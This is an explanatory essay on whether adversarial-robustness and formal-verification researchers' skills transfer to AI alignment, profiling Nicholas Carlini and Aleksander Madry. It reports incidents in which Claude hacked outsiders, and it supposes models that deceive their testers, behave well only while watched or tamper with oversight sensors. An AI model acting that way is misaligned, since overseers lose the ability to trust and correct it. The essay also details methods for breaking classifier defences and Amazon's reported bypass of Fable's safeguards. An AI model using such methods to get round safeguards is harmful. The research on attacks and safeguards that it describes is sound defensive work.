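# Adversarial-robustness and formal-verification researchers in frontier AI safety work: which of their skills carried over

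## Two research fields, and the dispute about whether they help with alignment

Researchers in adversarial robustness study how well a machine-learning model behaves when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers in formal verification write mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, that a system satisfies a stated property. Both branches of computer science developed largely in universities, and neither began as an attempt to make very capable AI systems do what people want.

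Since about 2023, several of the best-known academics in adversarial robustness and formal verification have joined the safety teams of AI companies, the board of OpenAI, and government bodies that test AI models. Whether their skills carry over matters in these posts. Their moves also bear on an older argument about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers hold that academic work on related topics does almost nothing for alignment. Others answer that it does help, if not through the papers, then by training the people who write them.

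### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, gave the photograph to an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture. It labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They then shifted every pixel by a tiny amount, in a direction they had computed from the classifier itself. The classifier labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, though a person sees no difference between the two.

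Random noise of the same size hardly ever has this effect. The change works because somebody chose it, so a classifier's average score on ordinary photographs gives little idea of how it will fare against an attacker. Robustness researchers use a worst-case condition instead. Let x be the picture, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the change. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

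Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change (often the largest shift in any one pixel value) and ε is the largest size the attacker is allowed. One harmful δ is enough to refute the claim, which stays unproven however many harmless ones are found. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If each can only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3 to the power 150,528 possible changes, a number about 71,800 digits long.

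Nobody tries them all. An attacker computes which small change raises the model's error fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats until the budget runs out. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), put this search inside the training of the model, as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

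L measures the model's error, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner step looks for the most damaging change to each training picture, and the outer step adjusts the model to do well despite that change. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the inner search cannot be guaranteed to find the worst change, because the error surface of a deep network has too many peaks and hollows. So when a model survives an attack, it may be robust, or the attack may have been weak. Certified robustness is meant to remove this doubt by guaranteeing mathematically that no change within the stated size alters the model's answer.

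All of this depends on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the panda case, the attacker wanted any wrong label, knew the classifier's inner workings and could change each pixel a little. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, so that threat model doesn't cover it. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) describes the goal as resistance to every attack in a certain class, and notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data does not guarantee resistance to new kinds.

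Defenders can also overestimate their own defences. Suppose someone protects a classifier by first rounding every pixel to a coarse scale. The standard search for an attack stalls because the rounding erases its tiny steps, and the defender reports success. An attacker who knows about the rounding can search using a smooth approximation of it instead, and may well find that the defence does very little. This is an adaptive attack, a test designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

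### Formal verification

An attacker looks for one failure. A verifier tries to show that there are none. The job involves a system, a specification (the precise statement of the property) and a proof that the first satisfies the second. Three lines of code are enough to show how they fit together:

```
if (x < 0)
    x = -x;
return x;
```

The program takes a whole number and should return it without its minus sign. The specification is that the result is at least zero for every x. The proof has two cases. If x is negative, the second line makes it positive. If x is zero or more, the program returns it unchanged. Together these cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, which testing could never do.

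This proof has two flaws, however. First, its specification is too weak, because a program that always returned 0 would also satisfy it. The specification needs a further clause requiring the result to equal either x or −x. Second, the proof treats x as an ideal whole number. A computer that stores x in 32 bits can represent −2,147,483,648 but not the matching positive number, and in Java, negating that value returns the same negative value. The reasoning, though sound for an ideal machine, therefore fails on a real one. Verification software can catch the second mistake if someone has described the machine's arithmetic to it, but it can't catch the first, because only the author knows what the program was for.

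The two fields overlap because the robustness condition above is a specification that a verifier can try to prove for a given network and picture. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this system does what its developers intend".

Students in either field learn habits as well as techniques, and the habits may carry over to AI safety work better. Robustness research teaches people to assume a capable opponent, to test their own defence harder than anyone else's because a rival will attack it anyway, and to publish breaks, which the field treats as contributions. Formal verification teaches people to write a property down before claiming that a system has it. They also learn to distrust loosely worded claims of safety, because a program that always returns 0 can be proved to satisfy a loosely worded specification.

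### The streetlight objection

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks most of his field works on "problems which are easy, rather than problems which are plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival". He compares it to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

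Wentworth explains this mainly by selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks a hard one, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier one and gets results. He continues, and funders keep paying him because they can see his output but can't easily judge whether it matters. Over time, the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth adds a second mechanism, which he calls flinching. In his example, Carol notices that a capable system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so the worst failures would leave no trace. She wonders for a few seconds how anyone could work without trustworthy feedback, can't see where to start, and returns to an easier question with a reason to justify the choice.

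Wentworth acknowledges that the selection story does not show that Bob's work is useless, since easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He takes the field's failure as given and refers doubters to other writing, including *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation. Soares expects a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly reach much further than before and its alignment fails to keep up, which would break many of the good properties people had established. He thinks most current research neglects this step. If he is right, we may learn little from proofs and tests on today's models about the systems that matter most. His complaint is much weaker if abilities and alignment grow together.

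Adversarial robustness fits Wentworth's description well, though he does not single out either it or formal verification. Robustness research has standard data sets, a single figure for accuracy under attack, and a new paper each time that figure improves. A commenter on the forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* made the same complaint about universities in general, saying that the need to publish pushes people towards present-day systems and "subproblems that don't take that long to solve". The post itself had argued the reverse, that writing papers forces researchers to be concrete and gives them the tight feedback that AI safety lacks.

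Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, doubts that success in a field with tight feedback is a sign of talent for alignment work. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he complains of researchers who choose problems on which they can "publish a paper claiming success". He also thinks that paying "legible geniuses from other fields" five million dollars apiece would not produce great alignment work. He argues that such people proved themselves where anyone can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, and may do worse where nobody can. In his view, they probably do not know where the real difficulties lie, and their funders could not tell whether they had found them. He concedes that a gifted person, especially a young one who is interested and has done the reading, has better odds than a random person.

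Yudkowsky's argument is about the researchers themselves, so it would apply even if every newcomer switched to the right problem on the first day. Wentworth's selection story is mostly about problems, but he also has views about recruits. He thinks the hard problems require roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and says that a doctorate in machine learning no longer reflects comparable technical ability, a remark that covers most robustness researchers.

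Wentworth and Yudkowsky both think outsiders could help, but they doubt that the usual credentials pick out the right people. Wentworth wants to recruit physicists, and Yudkowsky describes a better-run world in which half the people entering string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. Yudkowsky calls something close to the trait he is looking for "security mindset", and admits that he does not know how to train it into others. Work on adversarial robustness arguably trains it, or at least a version of it. Whether the habit carries over from image classifiers to systems with aims of their own is an empirical question, and researchers' careers are some of the only evidence available.

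Two later reviews attached to Wentworth's post dispute parts of it. One reviewer calls much of what he condemns "correct prioritization by tractability" and says he is wrong about the technical background of the students in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The other finds the post insightful but thinks people can do great alignment work by following a well-developed research taste, without confronting the whole problem directly.

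The dispute continues. In June, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) pointed out in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* how few safety researchers work directly on aligning systems far more capable than people. They soon changed the title to *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* because they decided the original was needlessly provocative, and added that they took no side on whether the small number of researchers was bad. One commenter counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment work on existing models and called it a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress does not help. The commenter thought that methods for supervising models and for deliberately probing them for failures would probably remain important as systems improve. Another participant asked how trial and error is supposed to work on a general intelligence that is already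 out of control.

That exchange has different implications for the two fields. Robustness researchers work by disciplined trial and error, proposing a defence, breaking it, and proposing another. This approach depends on breaks being survivable. Formal verification is meant to establish how a system will behave before it runs, which would suit someone who expects only one attempt, provided that anyone can write the specification.

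Some researchers disagree that robustness research is far removed from alignment. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for an academic readership with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. He later presented many of the same research areas, including adversarial robustness, as ways to reduce existential risk. He says the paper limited its discussion of existential risk because much of its intended audience would not have been receptive. Academics may therefore have had alignment-related reasons for work they justified in more ordinary terms when they published it, and a paper's stated purpose is a poor guide to its writers' skills.

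Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the counter-charge that the safety community trains, funds and publishes its own people, and has given up academic scrutiny in exchange for speed. In the article, language-processing researchers describe newcomers who rediscover existing methods. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, and one answer was that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers. The article's publisher gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest of the funders the article criticises, which makes the criticism somewhat easier to believe. If the criticism is fair, academics can contribute their experience of having strangers challenge their claims, as well as their results.

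### Results, tools and people

The transfer reply is the answer that academic work near alignment helps because something carries over. An early and unusually explicit version is *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, which a writer under the name "technicalities" posted in 2020. It estimates the relevant share of academic AI research as

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of work that goes into making AI more capable, and S is the share that goes into making existing systems safe. CS is the part of capability work that is also short-term safety work, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that is also relevant to the long-term problem. Between 84,000 and 103,000 academics work on AI, so even a small SR gives a large number. The writer discounts adjacent work by 80 per cent and still concludes that academia contributes on the same order as the researchers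 funded by effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of alignment research.

The disagreement is about the value of SL. Both terms of the formula contain SL, so the whole estimate is proportional to it. Anyone who thinks that present-day safety work has nothing to do with the long-term problem would set SL to zero, and the 100,000 academics would then add nothing to the estimate. The writer acknowledges that the relevance would be near zero if there were really two separate classes of problem.

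Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, thought the argument had about a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right. He replied that alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people who are trying to do something else will not help much with its core. The argument's writer then said their disagreement might also depend on how far general research skills transfer. He had been assuming a medium to high degree of transfer without saying so.

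It helps to take "something carries over" apart, because different things can carry over independently:

- **Results.** A theorem or a training method works on the new problem too. Training against an attacker is a candidate, and the 2020 post lists it among the academic ideas that alignment researchers have reused.
- **Tools.** Attack software, test protocols, solvers and proof checkers remain useful even where the original findings do not.
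- **People.** Someone who spent years on the old problem does better work on the new one because of it.

The claim about people can hold even when the others fail. A guarantee about pixel changes of size ε needs a picture, a correct label and a sensible measure of distance. If any of these is missing, as when the output is a page of advice or a sequence of actions, the guarantee doesn't apply. Tools have similar limits of format and scale. But a person can notice that the old assumptions no longer hold and start again with the same suspicion of untested claims. Shlegeris's objection doesn't apply to the claim about people, since a researcher who changes jobs can give the new problem full attention, but Yudkowsky's still does.

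Andrew Critch made much the same distinction in 2020, when he scored ten research areas separately for how much their output helps "existential safety" and for how much a researcher learns from working in them. Out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns changing conditions rather than an opponent, got 1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 4 for educational value. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, got 3 and 8. The educational score is higher in five of the ten areas. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and his list doesn't include adversarial robustness, so they can't settle the dispute. He gave out-of-distribution robustness a low helpfulness score because he expects progress on it will mostly let companies deploy AI sooner. On that view, researchers could become better at thinking about safety by writing robustness papers, even if the papers themselves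 did nothing for it.

The claim about people is also the hardest of the three to refute. Anyone can test whether a theorem applies, but a successful career has many possible causes, and famous academics tend to be talented and well connected whatever they studied.

### Five questions for each case

To get anything out of these careers, one has to ask the same things of each:

1. What did the post require?
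2. What did the person bring to it from the earlier field?
3. What public result followed?
4. Could someone without that training have done the same?
5. Was the task security, misuse safeguards or alignment?

The answers to the third question will be incomplete. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before release, and that this affected which projects people took on. If a researcher has little public work after joining a company, that is therefore only weak evidence that they achieved little, and it is not evidence of hidden success.

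On the fourth, the useful comparison is with a good security or machine-learning engineer who never wrote a robustness paper or a proof. If that engineer would have built the same test, the case shows that companies need capable staff, but not whether the research training was valuable. The evidence is better when a particular habit changed the outcome, for example when someone insisted on an adaptive attack and it broke a defence that had looked sound.

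The fifth matters most to a critic. Security means keeping intruders away from a company's models and systems, and misuse safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model to do harm. In both, the opponent is a human being and the task is to protect or restrict the model, which is close to the setting where robustness researchers trained. In alignment, the concern is the model's own aims. A researcher could do excellent work on safeguards for ten years without addressing that concern, and Wentworth could approve of all of it and still say that the main problem lies elsewhere.

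Security and alignment work overlap somewhat. Monitoring and access controls also limit the damage a badly aligned model can do, so security work may lower the danger without making any model better aligned. Researchers can also treat the model itself as the capable opponent, one that knows how its overseers test it and may behave well only while they watch. This brings their old habits much closer to the problem the critics have in mind. It also raises Carol's difficulty with the sensors, because a model that is good enough at deceiving its testers leaves them no visible sign of failure, such as the wrong label that an adaptive attack on a classifier produces.

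## Nicholas Carlini: from breaking image classifiers to testing models at Anthropic

Much of what researchers know about adaptive attacks comes from Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who spent years showing that published defences for image classifiers did not work. He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and joined Google Brain, which later merged into Google DeepMind. On his home page from his Google years, *Nicholas Carlini*, he says that most of his work is developing attacks on machine-learning systems to demonstrate their security and privacy risks. In March 2025 he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

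Carlini went to Anthropic to continue that research. By early 2026 he was also using the company's models to find flaws in other people's software, and this work led him to advise against releasing one of those models. His career therefore shows how well his skills carried over to the same research on different models and to a different kind of work.

### Taking one defence apart

A short paper that Carlini co-wrote as a doctoral student shows his method most clearly. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had proposed defensive distillation, a way of retraining a classifier so that known attacks stopped working. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against a known attack they had not originally tried. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, by Carlini and his adviser David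 Wagner (2016), showed that it gave no real protection.

To follow the argument, one needs to know how a classifier reaches its answer. It computes a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(z_i / T) / [ sum over all labels j of exp(z_j / T) ].

T is a constant called the temperature, and it is normally 1. Defensive distillation trains a network, the teacher, with T set to about 100. The teacher's probabilities then serve as training labels for a new network of the same shape, which is trained at the same temperature but used at T = 1. During training, the new network's scores grow about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T, and they stay that large when T is set back to 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the scores added up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

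Suppose an ordinary network gives three labels the scores 5, 2 and 0, which become probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. A small change to the picture moves these probabilities slightly, and an attacker can use that movement to decide what to change next. If the scores are 500, 200 and 0 instead, the probability of the middle label is about 10 to the power −130. A computer that uses 32-bit numbers stores this as zero, even after a small change to the picture, so the attacker has no slope to follow and the search stops. Papernot's attack, as he first described it, avoided this problem by using the raw scores, but it treated every change in a score as equally important. A move from −100 to −90 makes no difference to the classifier's answer, while a move from 10 to 0 can change it completely. Distillation made this weakness much worse by making all the scores larger.

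Once Carlini and Wagner understood why the attack failed, they fixed it by dividing the scores by T again before computing the slope and making two other minor changes. This raised its success rate on the distilled network from 0.45 to 96.4 per cent, while changing an average of 4.7 per cent of the pixels. The repaired attack worked 86 per cent of the time on an ordinary network. Although they had tuned it for the distilled one, the comparison gives no sign that distillation made the network safer.

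The procedure is to read the defence, work out what it relies on, build a test aimed at that, and report the new figure. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change. All three succeeded on every distilled network they tried. They could not explain why one older attack still failed against distillation after the same repair. They released their code and suggested that anyone with a new defence should at least check it against these attacks before trusting it.

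### Nine defences, then thirteen

Designers responded to that advice by testing against strong attacks that follow the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest), but some new defences survived by spoiling the gradient, which left the attack nothing useful to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker who knew the network's inner workings, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient. The three researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, using the threat model each team had chosen.

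Many of these defences pass the picture x through a cleaning step g before the classifier f looks at it. The step often has no usable slope, as with the rounding example in the previous section. But g(x) has to look much like x, or the classifier could no longer recognise it. An attacker can therefore run the real cleaning step when computing the answer, and pretend that its slope is 1 when working out which way to move:

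gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

Other defences alter the picture at random, so that any single gradient is misleading. If t is the random alteration, the attacker can average over many draws of it, because

gradient of E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ gradient of f(t(x)) ],

where E means the average over the random choices. One team had considered an attack across many random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging brought that team's accuracy down from 32.8 per cent to zero.

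Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence has merely spoiled the gradient. A one-step attack may do better than a many-step one, or an attacker who cannot see inside the network may do better than one who can. Random guessing may find failures that the gradient search missed. An attacker allowed to change the picture without limit may still sometimes fail, even though they could simply substitute a different picture. Any designer can run these checks without first working out how to break the defence.

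Two defences held up, and both trained the network on adversarial examples. One was the method of Madry and colleagues, which kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack. Madry's group had already run all the checks on the list. The other defence came with much weaker claims. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner won a best-paper award for this work at the machine-learning conference where they presented it.

Almost no new defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether the defences had improved too. They picked thirteen from three major conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and got past all of them. Aleksander Madry, whose own defence had survived in 2018, was one of the four authors.

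Their account of a defence called k-winners-take-all illustrates their work. Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next. This defence keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so even a tiny change to the picture can alter which numbers survive and make the output jump. The designers intended this to make the gradient useless. Tramèr's group noticed from the paper that the designers had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and had never tried some attacks that don't use gradients. The group ran a standard attack for 400 steps and found that the error swung wildly and the attack succeeded only by luck. They then plotted the error close to an ordinary picture and saw flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. A gradient describes only the flat stretch it is computed on, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture to smooth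 out the jumps. Accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0 per cent to 0.16 per cent. The designers had also trained the network on adversarial examples, which alone would have protected it far better, so the new component had made it worse.

| Defence | What it relied on | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy found | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with training on adversarial examples | Recoding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
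| Random resizing and padding | Randomness the attacker cannot predict | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | A separate network that cleans the picture first | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all, with training on adversarial examples | Sudden jumps in the output | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Another of the thirteen defences combined three networks with a lot of randomness. It was so unstable that it mislabelled unaltered pictures 5 to 10 per cent of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence got it wrong.

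Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before submitting the paper. One team never replied, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked. The paper says the teams had not tested their defences well enough to support their claims, but it does not say the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

The paper concluded that the tools needed to break the thirteen defences were already well known, so the fault lay in how people used them. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, so the group also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing. The designers had read the earlier papers and had the same software, and most of them had tried to attack their own work, but they still missed what Carlini and his co-authors found. The skill may be hard to learn from papers, which would support the view that the trained person is the valuable part. People may also try less hard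 to break a defence they want to publish. Probably both are true, and either way a company would benefit from hiring someone from outside the design team who has tested many defences.

The same pattern appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found that adaptive attacks overcame twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to give near-total protection.

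### Openness as a condition of employment

By the time of that study, Carlini had been at Anthropic for about seven months. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) explains the move publicly and is a shortened version of a document he had sent to colleagues at Google DeepMind. His complaint was about publication. He believes that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time, and that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without promotional puffery or legalistic hedging. He said that DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs, that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had kept publishing only by pushing papers through regardless of the rules. He kept the details private, so outsiders have only his side of the dispute, without examples to judge it by.

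He had spent several months choosing between Anthropic and founding a security non-profit, for which he had potential funders, and had briefly considered a university post. He gave three reasons for choosing a company:

- He could influence the design of the most advanced models before release, which he thought would give him the most impact in the near term.
- He thought he was better at building things himself than at advising other people on how to build them.
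- He could easily reverse the decision. If the job went badly he could leave after two months, whereas a non-profit or a university would deserve two or three years.

All of these are about how he would use his skills. The first is close to the strongest form of the transfer reply, that a person who can break models does more good where people are building them. He committed to only one year, saying the future was changing too fast for a longer promise to be realistic.

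Carlini expected Anthropic to be better after spending more than twenty hours talking to people there, from the founders to junior researchers. He reported that they favor publishing safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage, but keep their work on training and products private. He added that one should "never trust a company completely", and admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

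That admission limits what his case shows about openness in the industry. Companies compete for someone with his reputation, and he could leave. A new graduate has much less bargaining power, and the company's reviewers may decide which of their results appear. The 2025 study does suggest that Anthropic kept its word to Carlini, at least for research on published defences. The study also had co-authors at two rival companies, including Google DeepMind, so DeepMind had not stopped its own people from doing this kind of work.

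He stayed at Anthropic beyond the year. His profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists him as a research scientist at Anthropic who studies the bad things people could do with language models or to them. Press reports from June 2026 also place him there.

### How he changed his mind about AI hacking

Most of Carlini's earlier work was on attacks on models, and he was slow to believe that models could do much themselves. In 2019, when OpenAI suggested that its GPT-2 language model might be too dangerous to release, he thought the company was being unreasonable, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. For years he regarded language models as "fun toys" with no practical use, according to a March 2025 description quoted in rob137's *fun toys* (2026).

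By then his views had shifted. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he would not be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only kept improving in ordinary ways. In his career announcement a week earlier, he had said he did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years. He added that if it looked possible after his first year, he would probably have to reconsider his whole decision.

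That November, Carlini (2025) published an extended version of a keynote he had given to language-model researchers in October. *Are large language models worth it?* asks whether the models justify their risks and the harm they already do. In a passage quoted in hpc.social's *quoting nicholas carlini*, he points out that people justify building the models by appealing to extraordinary benefits, such as eliminating most cancer. He suggests that anyone who finds the extreme risks fanciful should ask whether the benefits they expect are enough to justify the risks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes another passage, in which Carlini expects criminals to use models to tailor blackmail to each victim. So he was already thinking about what people could do with a model some months before he saw Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed him.

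In February 2026 Carlini had several copies of Claude work in parallel to build a compiler. Chris Lattner, who has built well-known compilers, compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Carlini seems to have changed his opinion mostly by using the models. By 2024 he was spending hours a week with them, and he estimated that they made him at least 50 per cent faster at writing code for his projects.

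In early March 2026, a few weeks after he got access to Mythos, Carlini gave a talk to about 700 security researchers in San Francisco. Hindustan Times reports that he showed them serious flaws he had used Anthropic's AI to find in widely used software, including Linux, which runs on billions of devices. He had never found a bug in Linux before. He told them that current models were better than he was at finding such flaws, and that the two-decade balance between attackers and defenders was probably ending.

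Two days later he wrote to his colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet." In the memo, he described it as the first model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale.

Anthropic did hold the model back, releasing it on 7 April only to a small set of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction necessary. The timing fits the memo but does not show that the memo decided the matter, since Carlini's colleagues had access to the same model and may have reached the same view. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the delay among the choices that had hurt the company. The newsletter's writer agrees that these choices hurt the company, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced it to make several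 of them.

Carlini's reputation made Anthropic's warning about Mythos harder to dismiss, even though an AI company that calls its own product dangerous is also advertising it. He had spent his career showing that AI companies' claims were overstated. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, called him the field's "professional skeptic", though Guido's firm was helping Anthropic process the bugs and so had a stake in the story. Carlini's standing among security researchers did not persuade everyone in Washington, where the White House adviser David Sacks responded to the warning by pointing to what he called Anthropic's history of scare tactics.

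His robustness training probably contributed less to the discovery. Looking for flaws in an operating system is ordinary security work, and an experienced bug hunter with access to Mythos could have run the same demonstration. Carlini had no record of finding bugs in Linux, so the discovery is better evidence of the model's ability than of his. Within weeks, Thomas Ptacek, another security specialist, wrote that AI agents were about to transform the search for software flaws. His article isn't independent confirmation, because an interview with Carlini had partly inspired it. But Ptacek did not need a background in adversarial examples to be convinced.

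### Defending a safeguard in Washington

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, an updated version, and Fable 5, which added safety measures to limit misuse. Within days, Amazon's chief executive told officials that his researchers had found ways around Fable's safeguards. The US administration barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from both models, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone to comply. It then sent Carlini to Washington with other technical staff. Willison, drawing on an Axios report, writes that Carlini was due to meet the Commerce Department on 15 June with Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and Dave Orr, its head of safeguards.

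Carlini was now on a team arguing for a release, three months after he had argued against one. The two positions are compatible, because Fable had safeguards and the March memo was about Mythos. But he was also defending the product of his employer, a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, and his own papers are good reason to be suspicious when a developer vouches for its own safeguard. Anthropic said the bugs Fable had found were minor and that other public models could find them. Better evidence than the company's judgement comes from independent researchers who studied Amazon's report. They concluded that Amazon had not got the model to write attack code, which was what officials feared most.

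His earlier research was most directly useful in these talks. According to Hindustan Times, the team argued that nobody can guarantee safety in AI and that releasing Fable was still better than withholding it. According to the Axios report that Willison quotes, one solution would have been for Anthropic to make sure nobody could get round its safeguards, but this may be impossible. Carlini could explain why from experience. He had watched researchers fail for ten years to protect image classifiers, a far simpler goal, and had broken many of the defences himself. A good safeguards engineer could have made the same point, but without that experience.

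The Washington talks were about safeguards against misuse, and the March warning was also about misuse. Anthropic has separate teams for studying what models can do and for alignment. Its *Frontier Red Team* page describes work on models' capabilities and their implications for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and lists a post on software with machine-checked proofs. Its *Alignment* page describes work on training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and on testing whether it stays that way. Nothing Carlini has published since his move is mainly about a model's own aims. He has spoken to alignment researchers, but mostly to warn them how little his own field had achieved on an easier problem.

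A critic like Wentworth could therefore accept everything in this record and still not be persuaded. Carlini brought a rare skill at testing safeguards and a reputation that made people listen to his warning, and he used both to address the threat from human attackers. His habit of waiting for a demonstration also has a drawback. He took the hacking threat seriously after he had used a model that could carry it out, which was early enough in this case because Anthropic had not yet released the model. Soares fears a system whose alignment fails at the moment its abilities jump, and someone who needed to see that failure first would act too late.

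Security and alignment are harder to separate when a model hacks on its own. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then later walked the letter back. Deciding between these explanations requires working out what the system was relying on when it misbehaved, then designing a test to distinguish them. Carlini has done this kind of work with classifiers for years. However, Anthropic lists the assessment of the incidents on the Alignment team's page.

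## Aleksander Madry: from robust training to risk thresholds at OpenAI

Aleksander Madry's group at MIT developed one of the two defences that held up against attacks by Carlini and his co-authors in 2018. In 2023 Madry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which evaluated whether new models could contribute to a catastrophe, and he ran it until July 2024. He had measured how well image classifiers withstood attacks, but now he had to help decide how dangerous a language model must be before OpenAI holds it back. Nobody had a data set or a unit of measurement for that.

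### One step of robust training

Madry's method trains a classifier on the most damaging changes an attacker could make to its pictures. With x as the picture, θ as the classifier's adjustable numbers, L as its error and ε as the most that any pixel may change, a single training step goes like this:

1. Shift every pixel of x by a random amount no larger than ε.
2. Work out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase L. Move each pixel a small fixed distance α in the harmful direction, then pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value.
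3. Repeat step 2 a set number of times. The result is x + δ.
4. Adjust θ to reduce L on x + δ, instead of on x.

The experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used pixel values from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 repetitions. For example, the random shift might take a pixel from 0.50 to 0.45. If raising the pixel's value always increases the error, the value rises by 0.01 each time, reaches its limit of 0.80 after 35 repetitions, and stays there for the last five.

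Step 4 treats δ as fixed, even though the worst δ depends on θ. By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, this shortcut still lowers the worst-case error if the error changes smoothly and δ really is the worst change. Neither condition held exactly for these networks, so Madry and his colleagues relied on experiments, in which the error on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

They also needed evidence that the search was finding something close to the worst change. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test pictures. The searches ended at many different changes, but the resulting errors were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not do much better. They acknowledged that there might still be a far worse change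 that the search had missed.

On MNIST, the robustly trained network classified 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack Madry's group tried. A one-step attack had cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the robustly trained network scored 87.3 per cent on unaltered pictures and 45.8 per cent when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The same design scored 95.2 per cent on unaltered pictures with normal training, so robust training lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight points. The group called the CIFAR-10 network's robustness "still far from satisfactory", published the code and invited others to attack both networks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later attacked the CIFAR-10 network but did not lower its accuracy further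 than the group's own attack had.

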